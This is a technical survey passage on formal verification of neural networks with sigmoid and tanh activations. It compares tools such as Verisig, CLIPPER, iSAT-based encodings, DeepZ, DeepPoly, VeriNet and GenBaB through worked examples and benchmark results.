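SHERLOCK combines local search with a solver for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. DeepGO's running time does not consistently rise with the number of neurons. It took less time on the network with 1,000 neurons than on either network with 500. The comparison with the other tools is rougher because Ruan and colleagues copied the other tools' times from an earlier paper and trained their own six networks on the same data, so the networks may not be identical. DeepGO ran on a notebook, though, and the others on a 23-core workstation.

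They also analysed seven digit classifiers with 5 to 19 layers, letting eight of 196 pixels take any value from black to white. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence started at 99.95% and could fall no lower than 74.36%. No other class could exceed 25.64%, so no change to those eight pixels could alter the classification. For an image of a 9 and the deepest network, the confidence could fall to 1.8%, so a counterexample exists.

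These experiments provide less support for sigmoid and tanh than the theory does. SHERLOCK and Reluplex accept only ReLU networks, and Ruan and colleagues do not say that any of the networks they timed used sigmoid or tanh.

DeepGO's "safe" verdict is sound only if K is a proven upper limit. To speed up the search, however, DeepGO replaces K with the steepest slope seen so far between neighbouring test points, times a factor above 1. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* uses the same rule. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many runs, but the search stops after finitely many. As the narrow bump showed, a constant estimated from samples can make a false property look proved.

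### When the network steers a machine

A controller is harder to verify because its output at one step affects its input at the next. Suppose a machine's position p starts between −1 and 1, and the controller moves it by −0.5p at each step. The position halves every time, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero.

Now suppose that the verifier bounds the position and the controller's output separately. If p is between −1 and 1, the move is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier bounds the new position between −1.5 and 1.5. These bounds ignore that the move is always opposite to the position. The estimated range grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 on either side of zero after ten steps.

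Cutting the starting range into pieces helps because each piece starts out narrower, but each piece's range still grows by half per step. The verifier needs 58 pieces to prove that the machine is within 1 of zero after ten steps, and about 3,300 to prove it after 20. With two such coordinates, the ten-step proof needs 58², or 3,364 pieces. The number of pieces therefore grows exponentially with both the number of steps and the number of coordinates that vary at the start, even though the controller is a single multiplication.

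The explosion in this example comes entirely from the way the verifier bounds the step. If it records the move as −0.5p instead of as a range, it finds the exact answer with one piece. When the network and the physics are nonlinear, a verifier cannot keep the relationship between p and the move exactly, but it can keep most of it with linear functions or polynomials.

A verifier can also split the set of states again later in the run, which multiplies the cases too. Halving both coordinates at each of ten steps would produce 4¹⁰ pieces, or about a million.

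### Verisig: a sigmoid as a differential equation

Verisig, the tool that Ivanov and colleagues introduced along with their decidability theorem, does not grid the activation curve. For a fixed number x, define g(t) = σ(tx). This function starts at σ(0) = 0.5, reaches σ(x) at t = 1, and obeys

g′(t) = x · g(t) · (1 − g(t))

If x = 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Each neuron becomes a quantity that changes over an artificial unit of time, and each layer becomes a stage in which all its neurons change together. At the end of a stage, the system computes the weighted sums for the next layer and resets every g to 0.5. Tanh works the same way with a slightly different equation.

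A vehicle's motion also follows differential equations, so the network and vehicle can be combined into one system and analysed with a general tool. Ivanov and colleagues use Flow*, which encloses all possible trajectories in a tube described by polynomials with error bounds. The polynomials preserve much of the relationship between state and control, which would be lost if each were bounded by a separate range.

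Their first case study is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. The property to verify is that it reaches the top with a reward of at least 90, where the controller loses reward for using a lot of power.

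Verisig could not handle the whole starting range at once, because the network behaves very differently depending on where the car starts. Ivanov and colleagues cut the range into 13 pieces, between 0.005 and 0.03 wide. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them in 8 to 24 minutes each, about three hours in total. It failed on the last piece, from −0.6 to −0.59, because the property is false there. Starting at −0.6, the car earned a reward of only 88.

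The second case study is a quadrotor that follows a planned path. Its controller has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and must keep the quadrotor within 0.32 metres of the plan for 30 steps. The state has six coordinates, three for position and three for velocity, all relative to the plan. Only two varied at the start, each by up to 0.05 metres either way, and cutting each range into four gave 16 pieces. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within the limit for all 16, taking between 11 and 59 minutes for each and seven and a half hours in total. If all six coordinates varied and each range had to be cut into four, there would be 4,096 pieces, which would take about 80 days at the same average.

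The quadrotor took longer than the car partly because its controller chooses one of eight actions at each step. When a set of states allows more than one choice, Verisig has to follow each one. In the worst case, it would have to follow 8³⁰ sequences of actions, or about 10²⁷. The proofs finished, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the flight.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested how Verisig's running time depends on network size. They trained Mountain Car controllers with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer, and computed the output range of each network without the car. For comparison, they bounded each sigmoid with roughly 100 straight pieces and gave the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.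 Gurobi's running time was also unpredictable. It solved one nine-layer network much faster than the eight-layer network of the same width.

This is evidence that depth alone need not cause an explosion in a sigmoid network. However, the input region was tiny, with position between −0.52 and −0.5 and velocity fixed at zero. Over a wider region, a deep network's bounds may become so loose that the region must be split, and the linear growth applies only to the time for each piece.

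Computing each sigmoid by following its differential equation is slow. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues therefore replace the equation with a Taylor polynomial around the middle of the neuron's input range, plus a proven error bound. A quadratic Taylor polynomial is off by at most r³/48 at a distance r from the middle, because the sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 1/8 in absolute value. For r = 0.5 the error is at most 0.0026, and halving r reduces the bound eightfold. This makes splitting effective, but the error grows quickly as a neuron's input range widens.

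They report that the new version is about ten times faster on Mountain Car, the quadrotor, a cruise control system and an autonomous racing car, with no loss of precision. Gurobi kept up on small networks with few inputs. It became much slower and gave looser bounds when they enlarged the network, widened the input region or added inputs. They also compared the new version with NNV, a tool that analyses the network and the vehicle in turn. When both tools were set to take about the same time on the cruise control system, NNV's estimate of the reachable states was much larger. They think this is because NNV adds error each time it passes a set from one analysis to the other, as in the halving example.

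### Splitting states and neurons over a whole run

More recent tools split states and neurons together. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle, and say that current solvers cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous systems. Their tool, CLIPPER, unrolls the system's run into one computation that alternates between the controller and the physics. It then bounds every curved part from above and below with linear functions, which gives linear bounds on the final state in terms of the initial one.

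CLIPPER does use a grid for the physics. For each formula in the equations of motion, it computes upper and lower bounds at the points of a grid over the formula's variables, then fits one plane above all these bounds and one below. The grid does not cover the network's inputs, so its size depends on the physics formulas, not the controller.

If the bound is too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can halve the range of an initial state, a state at a later step, or a neuron's input, and it picks the split that it estimates will tighten the bound most. Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting at later steps with splitting only the initial states on two systems, stopping each run at 96 pieces. Splitting at later steps made the final set of reachable states 1.4 times smaller for one system and 1.7 times smaller for the other, and took 15 to 25% longer.

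They evaluated CLIPPER on the 12 problems in the 2025 neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Four of the problems turned out to have violations, and for those they measured only the time the tools took to compute the reachable states. The table gives the times in seconds for the other eight. A dash means the tool gave no conclusive answer or does not accept the problem.

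| System | State coordinates | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Unicycle (simple wheeled vehicle) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | – | – | – |
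| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, one more than CORA. OvertPoly uses a similar grid for the physics but turns the network into an exact set of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, which requires ReLU. It therefore can't handle seven of the 12 problems, whose controllers use other activations. OvertPoly does not accept eight problems in total, including these seven. CLIPPER solved six of those eight, though in three it only had to compute the reachable states, so it handled at least five of the seven non-ReLU controllers.

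CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems, which all involve turning vehicles. CLIPPER encloses the reachable states at each step in an axis-aligned box, which has to grow to contain the true set when that set rotates. CORA uses shapes that can tilt. Akinwande and colleagues think that CORA's representation takes much more computation as state coordinates and neurons are added, which would explain why it failed on attitude control.

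No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state coordinates, or the docking problem, which has only four. So the number of coordinates is not the only thing that makes these problems hard.

The proofs in the table all concern a discrete-time version of each system. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with a rule that, at each step, adds the current rate of change times the length of the step. A real vehicle could enter a forbidden region between two steps or drift away from this approximation. Discretising time thus leaves a gap like the one between grid points, and carrying the proofs over to the continuous system would require an error bound for the steps.

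## Cutting the activation curve into pieces for a solver

A grid over inputs or system states leaves the activation functions unchanged. The opposite approach keeps the inputs continuous and divides the sigmoid into pieces, so that a solver built for simple arithmetic can handle it.

### From a curve to a formula

To check a network with an SMT solver, a program writes an equation for every weighted sum, a condition for every activation, the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property. Values that satisfy all of these describe a violation. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds, provided that the conditions allow everything the real neurons can do.

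Take one sigmoid neuron whose input x lies between 0 and 4, and cut the curve at the three points 0, 2 and 4, where its values are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982. The simplest encoding puts a box around each piece, as Albarghouthi's if-then rules do:

if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, then 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.881

if 2 ≤ x ≤ 4, then 0.880 ≤ y ≤ 0.983

Rounding the lower limits down and the upper limits up keeps the curve inside the boxes. Line segments follow the curve more closely:

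if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, then y = 0.5 + 0.19x

if 2 ≤ x ≤ 4, then y = 0.88 + 0.05(x − 2)

But the segments are not sound. Consider the property that y stays below 0.7 when x is between 0 and 1. It is false, since sigmoid(1) is 0.731. The segment only reaches 0.69, so the solver finds no violation and the verifier wrongly answers "safe". The curve rises above the first segment by up to 0.042 and above the second by up to 0.023, and adding these errors turns each segment into a strip that contains the curve:

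if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, then 0.5 + 0.19x ≤ y ≤ 0.542 + 0.19x

if 2 ≤ x ≤ 4, then 0.88 + 0.05(x − 2) ≤ y ≤ 0.903 + 0.05(x − 2)

The solver can now reach y = 0.732 at x = 1, and evaluating the neuron at that input confirms the violation. One can also keep the bare segments and require a margin larger than the total output error they can cause.

Boxes are sound from the start, but they are crude. For example, y stays below 0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and the strip proves this at once. The box allows y = 0.85 at x = 0.3, where the neuron's real output is 0.574, so the solver reports a false violation, called a spurious counterexample. Cutting the box at x = 1 removes it, because y can then be at most 0.732 for x between 0 and 1.

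The solver can rule out many combinations of pieces without trying each one. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The solver first treats each inequality as a true-or-false symbol and chooses a piece for each neuron so that the logical structure is satisfied. A second program then checks whether the chosen inequalities are compatible. If they aren't, it returns the ones that conflict, and the solver never again tries a combination containing that conflict. For example, suppose one neuron receives x and another receives 3 − x. They cannot both have an input above 2. With 18 other neurons of two pieces each, this conflict rules out 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations.

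### Pulina and Tacchella's refinement loop

In their survey, Leofante and colleagues trace automated verification of neural networks back to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, covers the sigmoid with boxes of a fixed width and passes the resulting formula to a solver called HySAT. If HySAT finds no violation, the network is safe. If it finds one, NeVer runs the real network on that input. If the output is forbidden, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, NeVer makes the boxes narrower and starts again.

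The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (decomposition.al, 2016) points out that this loop's refinement step uses no information about the spurious counterexample except that there was one. The loop therefore can't identify which neuron's box was too coarse, so it narrows them all. Halving the boxes doubles the number of pieces per neuron, which multiplies the possible combinations by 8 for three neurons and by about a million for 20.

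Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to repair the network. The output HySAT returns in such a case is wrong, but the input is valid and lies where the network's behaviour is hard to bound. They added these inputs, with correct labels, to the training data, and after retraining the range of outputs lay closer to the safe range. This repair retrains the network in every round, so it suits only networks that train quickly, as the original did in 0.64 seconds.

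The case study is a network that predicts the position of the end of a six-joint robot arm from its joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, and the property to verify is that its prediction stays within given bounds. According to decomposition.al, the task needs no learning because simple geometry gives the position exactly, and clamping the output to the permitted range would guarantee the property without verification. Both are fair criticisms of the case study, but neither affects the soundness of the method.

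Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later tested how far this approach could go by comparing the leading SMT solvers on networks of this kind. They also added further properties, including a form of local robustness. According to Katz and colleagues, the largest network in this line of work had 20 hidden nodes. The survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote gives a similar scale, with activation functions "in the order of tens", and reports that the encoding hardly scales to deep networks.

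Cutting the curve may not be what causes this limit. A 2015 paper by Karsten Scheibler and colleagues applied an SMT solver for non-linear arithmetic instead of reducing the problem to linear pieces, and Leofante and colleagues report essentially the same limitations for that method. A general-purpose solver could therefore have trouble with a few dozen sigmoid neurons whether or not the curve is cut first. In *pyNeVer*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella describe their group's later tool, which takes a different approach, based on abstraction and inspired by ERAN, a tool that bounds the values in a network layer by layer.

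### Boxes against the exact function in one solver

Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, tested whether the cutting itself does harm by keeping the solver and the networks fixed and changing only the encoding. The solver, iSAT, is a successor of HySAT and accepts the exponential function.

iSAT keeps an interval for every variable and shrinks the intervals with propagation rules. Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −1 and 3 and other constraints put its output between 0.1 and 0.6. Since the sigmoid increases, the output must be at least sigmoid(−1), or 0.269. Working backwards, an output of at most 0.6 means an input of at most 0.405. Both intervals have shrunk, and the change carries over to neighbouring neurons. When no rule can shrink anything further, iSAT cuts one variable's interval in two and examines each half.

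The researchers wrote the sigmoid in three ways:

- As a dedicated rule, which they added to iSAT and which makes the two deductions above in one step.
- As basic arithmetic, z · (1 + e^(−x)) = 1, which uses the solver's existing rules for multiplication, addition and the exponential.
- As boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8, with one unbounded box on each side, which makes 34 boxes per neuron.

The dedicated rule and the arithmetic version give the same intervals apart from rounding, because x appears only once in the equation, but they take different numbers of steps. With the exact function, iSAT cuts an interval only when it can deduce nothing more, and it can cut anywhere. The boxes instead fix 33 cuts per neuron in advance, whether or not the property needs them.

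The first condition in the printed box formula applies to inputs below 8 instead of below −8. Taken literally, it contradicts the other conditions for every input between −8 and 8, so the solver could "prove" almost anything. One missing minus sign is enough to make the encoding unsound. The error must be a misprint, because if the program had contained it, the boxes would have proved far more in the experiments than they did.

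The test networks imitate a safety function for trains. From a train's speed, its position and the position of a stationary train ahead, the network decides whether to brake. The 16 networks have two to five hidden layers of 12 to 100 neurons, or 24 to 500 neurons in total. The solver had four hours to look for an input at which the network does not brake, in each of four scenarios:

- any input at all
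- only inputs with a positive distance between the trains
- a distance of 20 kilometres
- a speed above 25 metres per second with both trains on the same 800 metres of track

| Encoding of the sigmoid | Runs finished, of 64 | Total time, with timeouts counted as 4 hours | Networks proved in the 800-metre scenario, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated rule | 36 | 4.9 days | 2 |
| Basic arithmetic | 32 | 5.7 days | 2 |
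| Boxes | 26 | 7.1 days | 0 |

The boxes were clearly the slowest. Timeouts make up most of the totals, and the difference is larger without them. Finished runs averaged about 8 minutes with the dedicated rule, 18 with basic arithmetic and 45 with boxes, although the three encodings did not finish the same runs. Grundt and colleagues also found some runs in which the boxes were much faster, but they concluded that the box encoding is not worthwhile for either speed or quality of results and dropped it from their later tests.

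Most of these runs, however, reveal little about the solver's ability to prove a property. With 20 kilometres between the trains there is no need to brake, so a well-trained network violates "always brake" there, and almost certainly in the two broader scenarios too. The solver only had to find one violation. In the 800-metre scenario, the train has at most 400 metres left after the safety distance. Stopping from 25 metres per second within 400 metres takes a deceleration of 0.78 metres per second squared, and the assumed maximum is 0.7, so the network should always brake. Only this scenario calls for a proof. The dedicated rule found one for two of the 16 networks, both with two hidden layers, one with 25 neurons per layer and the other with 50. With boxes, iSAT ran out of time on one of these two and returned an inconclusive candidate on the other.

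Grundt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the boxes are slow because they add so many logical choices. The boxes are also very inaccurate. The sigmoid rises by 0.122 between 0 and 0.5, and a box over that interval allows any output in that range for any input. A strip around a line segment over the same interval would be at most 0.003 high, about 40 times narrower, for the same number of pieces. The experiment also left out Pulina and Tacchella's refinement loop, so a spurious counterexample ended the run instead of leading to narrower boxes.

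A more basic reason not to generalise the result to all piecewise encodings is that cutting the curve is meant to make the problem linear, so that fast linear solvers can solve it. For a solver like iSAT, which can handle the exponential directly, the boxes are extra work. The better test of segments is the Verisig paper's comparison with Gurobi, whose running time grew exponentially with depth.

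Long sums, as well as the sigmoid, caused trouble in iSAT. The solver took exponentially long to prepare formulas containing them because it stored each sum as an unbalanced chain of additions, about 100 steps deep for a sum over 100 incoming neurons. Both preparation and solving became much faster after the researchers rearranged the sums into balanced trees. They compared the three encodings before this change and ran the later tests, without boxes, after it.

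One of the later tests was to prove that the network always brakes when the distance is below the 400-metre safety margin and the speed is between 20 and 80 metres per second. iSAT proved this for six of the 16 networks with the dedicated rule and for two with basic arithmetic. The two largest of the six each have 200 hidden neurons, one in two layers of 100 and the other in four layers of 50. iSAT did not prove the property for the smaller network with two layers of 25, so success did not depend on size alone.

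The other test used two digit classifiers with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons and let every pixel change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking 20 images on both networks against each of the nine wrong digits gave 360 questions. With the dedicated rule, the solver answered 119 of them within four hours, each time with a proof, and with basic arithmetic it answered 118. The paper mistakenly reports these as 119 and 118 networks proved safe, though there were only two networks. Proving local robustness for an image requires all nine answers on the same network, so 119 answers cover at most 13 of the 40 image-network pairs.

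These sigmoid networks are far larger than those the early work with boxes could handle, probably largely because each pixel changes by at most 0.01. This keeps many neurons' inputs within short intervals, where the sigmoid is nearly straight and the solver has little to split.

### Solvers with the exact exponential

In *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) returned to the question of the 2012 comparison, which they describe as the last of its kind. They tested how well standard solvers with default settings handle exact activation functions. In their application, predictive maintenance of electric motors, a network predicts two motor temperatures and the torque from nine sensor readings, such as voltage, current and speed.

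The researchers trained five architectures with each of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Three had one hidden layer, of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and two had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 or 32 and 16 neurons. The property to verify was that if no reading changes by more than ε, every output changes by less than δ. With three values of ε (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two of δ (0.1 and 1), this gives 30 problems per activation function. The time limit was one hour.

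On the ReLU problems, MathSAT and CVC5 each solved 29 of 30, and Z3 and Yices2 each solved 26. Only MathSAT and CVC5 accept the exponential function. MathSAT solved seven of the 30 sigmoid problems, all with δ = 1, and none of the 30 tanh problems. CVC5 solved none of the 60. The table gives MathSAT's times in seconds for the problems with δ = 1, and a dash marks a timeout.

| Hidden neurons | ReLU, ε = 0.001 / 0.01 / 0.1 | Sigmoid, ε = 0.001 / 0.01 / 0.1 |
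|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 / 0.03 / 4.6 | 2.4 / 1.9 / 6.1 |
| 16 + 8 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 5.1 | 209 / 54 / 796 |
| 32 | 0.05 / 0.5 / 183 | 1,475 / – / – |
| 32 + 16 | 0.2 / 20 / – | – / – / – |
| 64 | 0.07 / 8.4 / 2,891 | – / – / – |

For the smallest ε, going from 16 to 32 sigmoid neurons multiplied the time by about 600. The ReLU times also grew, but mainly for the largest ε, where many neurons can be on either piece.

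The seven proofs are weaker than they look. The researchers scaled the data to lie between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1, depending on the activation function. If they used 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, as its output range suggests, then δ = 1 is the full range of the data, and the proofs guarantee only that a small change in the readings cannot move a prediction from one end of that range to the other.

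With δ = 0.1, every ReLU problem had a counterexample, and Z3 and Yices2 found each in under 0.2 seconds. The result is odd for ε = 0.001, because an output would have to change 100 times as much as any reading. Perhaps the reference outputs in the formulas did not exactly match the networks' actual outputs. If the sigmoid networks also had counterexamples, MathSAT failed to confirm any within an hour, although running the network once on the right input would have confirmed one.

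The way the formula was written may have contributed to the failure on tanh. Guidotti and colleagues define tanh(x) as (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)), where x appears four times. A solver that bounds each operation separately ignores the fact that all four are the same x. For x between 0 and 1, it gets a numerator of up to 2.35 and a denominator as low as 1.37, which gives an upper limit of 1.72, although tanh never exceeds 0.77 on that interval. Writing tanh(x) as 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1 leaves a single x and gives the exact range. The solvers in the study may use better methods, but the simpler form would have been worth trying.

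This study did not cut the activation curves into pieces, yet the solvers still failed at 32 neurons for all but the smallest ε, so discretisation cannot explain why these networks were hard to verify. The results for ReLU, whose two straight pieces need no approximation, suggest that a few exact pieces can be much easier for a solver than a smooth curve.

The remaining option is to change the network instead of the encoding. *Extending Neural Network Verification* (2023) covers the hard sigmoid and hard tanh exactly, as does the method of Antal and colleagues discussed earlier, so a network that uses them needs no error term. A proof for a hard sigmoid network does not apply to an ordinary sigmoid network with the same weights, because the two functions differ. For example, the hard sigmoid that joins 0 and 1 with a straight line between −2 and 2 is 1 at x = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881.

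### Lookup tables and fixed-point programs

Sigmoid networks on small devices often read the sigmoid from a table instead of computing the exponential function. The program stores numbers in fixed point, as whole multiples of a step such as 1/16, and the table holds one output for each possible input. A software model checker can verify the program together with its table by translating them into a formula about the bits of the program's variables and passing that formula to a solver.

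With steps of 1/16 and inputs from −8 up to but not including 8, the table has 256 entries. The program uses this table as its activation function, so the verifier needs no error term for it. The proof covers every input that the number format can represent, and it includes the rounding and any overflow that the program produces. Most verifiers do not account for these differences between the real-number function and the deployed program.

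But the proof does not carry over to the real-number network. Suppose the program rounds both the input and the output of one sigmoid neuron to the nearest sixteenth, and the property is that the output stays below 0.627 for inputs from 0 to 0.53. The largest input rounds to 0.5, for which the table gives 0.625, so the program satisfies the property. The real sigmoid reaches 0.629 and violates it. The program can also violate a property that the real sigmoid satisfies. For inputs up to 0.48, the real sigmoid stays below 0.62, but 0.48 rounds to 0.5, and the program outputs 0.625.

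A bound on the rounding error would connect the two. Rounding the output changes it by at most 1/32. Rounding the input also shifts it by at most 1/32, which changes the output by at most 1/128 because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Each neuron in this format is therefore within 0.04 of the real sigmoid at the same input. Weighted sums add their own errors. If the program rounds each of 100 products to the nearest sixteenth before adding them, the sum can be off by about 3, so a proof for the program would guarantee very little about the original network. Finer steps reduce the error, but each halving of the step doubles the length of the table.

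A verifier might also use a table in place of the exact sigmoid that the deployed program computes. The proof then applies to the deployed network only if each entry holds the lowest and highest output for all inputs that share it, which turns the table into Pulina and Tacchella's boxes.

Any question about a fixed-point program can in principle be answered, because the program has finitely many inputs. The tie σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, which interval bounds cannot settle however finely the range is split, takes 129 runs in steps of 1/16 between −4 and 4. But a table with 256 rows gives a solver more than seven times as many cases per neuron as the 34 boxes that slowed iSAT down. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers also involves up to 256 one-bit products. A layer that connects 100 neurons to 100 others needs 10,000 multiplications, or up to 2.6 million one-bit products, although fixed weights with many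 zero bits remove many of them.

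## Benchmarks of methods that bound whole regions

The leading verifiers of recent years start with no cuts, whereas a lookup table with 256 rows per neuron fixes every cut in advance. These verifiers enclose each sigmoid or tanh between two straight lines over the range of inputs it can receive, then carry those lines through the layers to bound the output. A single pass covers the whole input region, even if all 784 pixels of an image vary. The method's usefulness depends on how loose the bound is and what the verifier does when it is too loose.

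### One sigmoid neuron between two lines

When a sigmoid neuron's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output y ranges from 0.269 to 0.953. Because the input interval includes zero, neither the upper nor the lower bounding line can follow the S-shaped curve closely everywhere.

A box gives the output the full range from 0.269 to 0.953 at every x. DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* in 2018, uses two parallel lines instead. Their slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, which here is 0.045. The lower line starts at the curve's left end and the upper line finishes at its right end:

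0.269 + 0.045(x + 1) ≤ y ≤ 0.953 + 0.045(x − 3)

This pair of parallel lines encloses the smallest area of any that keeps the output between 0.269 and 0.953. The lines are still 0.503 apart vertically at every x, compared with 0.684 for the box.

VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* in 2020, lets the two lines have different slopes and minimises the area between each line and the curve. For the upper line it first tries the straight line joining the curve's two ends. If that line cuts below the curve, it tries the tangent at the middle of the interval, and if that also fails, it takes the tangent that passes through the curve's left end. The rule for the lower line is the mirror image. In this example the line joining the ends lies below the curve, so it serves as the lower line, and the tangent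 at x = 1 serves as the upper one:

0.269 + 0.171(x + 1) ≤ y ≤ 0.731 + 0.197(x − 1)

The average gap is now only 0.120. The gap is widest at x = 3, where the upper line reaches 1.124 even though a sigmoid never exceeds 1.

Suppose the network then computes y − 0.1x, which it can do if one connection skips a layer. The true maximum is 0.681. The table shows what a verifier can prove from the upper line alone.

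| Enclosure of the neuron | Area between the lines | Upper limit proved for y − 0.1x |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2.73 | 1.053 |
| Parallel lines, as in DeepZ | 2.01 | 0.872 |
| Smallest area, as in VeriNet | 0.48 | 0.824 |
| Upper tangent with slope 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.681 |

The tangent with slope 0.1 encloses more area than VeriNet's line but gives the exact maximum, because its slope matches the next operation in the network. This is why Chevalier and colleagues tune slopes to the final output. In this example, their formula allows the upper line any slope from 0.045 to 0.236. The lower line is fixed, because the line joining the ends is already the tightest.

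Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in the next. VeriNet's lines bound y − 0.1x between 0.369 and 0.824, but its real range ends at 0.681, so a neuron that receives this value gets an input interval 46% wider than necessary. Over short intervals, the gap between a curve and its lines grows roughly with the square of the width, which makes that neuron's gap about twice as large as it needs to be. In a deep network this can repeat at every layer, which is why these methods work best on small input regions.

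### DeepZ, DeepPoly and VeriNet

The abstract of the DeepZ paper lists support for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, but the best-known result it reports is for a ReLU network, as the paper's appendix shows. DeepZ proved 97% of robustness properties at ε = 0.1 on that network, which had 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average. The network was trained with DiffAI, which uses similar bounds during training and tends to produce networks that are easy to verify. The largest sigmoid and tanh networks in the experiments had 4,804 units, about one eighteenth as many.

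Even so, DeepZ's results on those networks were good for 2018. The table gives the share of properties proved, with one property for each of the first 100 test images.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six layers of 500 | 3,010 | 0.03 | 74% | 74% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 82% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, six layers of 500 | 3,010 | 0.0012 | 82% | 46% |

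The average time was at most 35 seconds on the first network, 22 on the second and 90 on the third. For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives ε as 0.012, but the horizontal axis of the corresponding plot ends at 0.0012, so the text probably has a misplaced decimal point. The networks in the first and last rows had adversarial training, which shows a network altered images so that it learns to resist them. The two CIFAR-10 networks were also trained against different amounts of change, so their results do not isolate the effect of the activation function.

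DeepZ writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms that range from −1 to 1, and neurons can share these terms. In the worked example,

x = 1 + 2e₁

y = 0.611 + 0.090e₁ + 0.251e₂

The shared term e₁ represents how x and y rise together, and e₂ covers the height of the strip. A ReLU neuron needs a new term only if its input can be either positive or negative, so analysing a ReLU network takes little computation when ε is small. A sigmoid or tanh neuron needs a new term unless its input can take only one value, so running time on these networks hardly depends on ε.

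*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes the successor, DeepPoly, which gives each neuron an upper and a lower linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, as well as constant upper and lower bounds. To bound a neuron, DeepPoly replaces earlier neurons with their linear bounds, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. The paper's example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and the ReLU neurons max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). Each neuron is at most 2, so box bounds limit their sum to 4. DeepPoly bounds the neurons from above by 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, while the true maximum is 2.

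DeepPoly proved more than DeepZ in Singh and colleagues' benchmarks. Its ReLU networks again had up to 88,500 units, while its sigmoid and tanh networks had 3,010. VeriNet's largest networks, with over 50,000 nodes, also used ReLU, so none of the three headline sizes is evidence about S-shaped activations.

### Splitting S-shaped neurons

If the bound cannot settle the property, a verifier can use branch and bound, splitting one neuron's input range at a time. With ReLU, enough splits at zero leave only linear problems, so the search must end, but a sigmoid stays curved after any number of splits. For this reason Henriksen and Lomuscio call VeriNet complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and tanh.

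The verifier also has to decide where to cut. The neuron with inputs from −1 to 3 had an area of 0.48 between its lines. Recomputing VeriNet's lines separately on each side of one cut gives:

| Position of the cut | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| No cut | 0.48 |
| 0, as for ReLU | 0.28 |
| 1, the middle of the interval | 0.097 |
| 1.3 | 0.080 |

Cutting at zero separates the convex part from the concave part, but it leaves the long stretch from 0 to 3 in one piece. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi et al., 2024) addresses this with GenBaB, a framework that computes good cutting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table, so that choosing a cut takes little time during verification. GenBaB covers sigmoid, tanh and other curved activations, as well as operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications inside vision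 transformers. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2023 and 2024.

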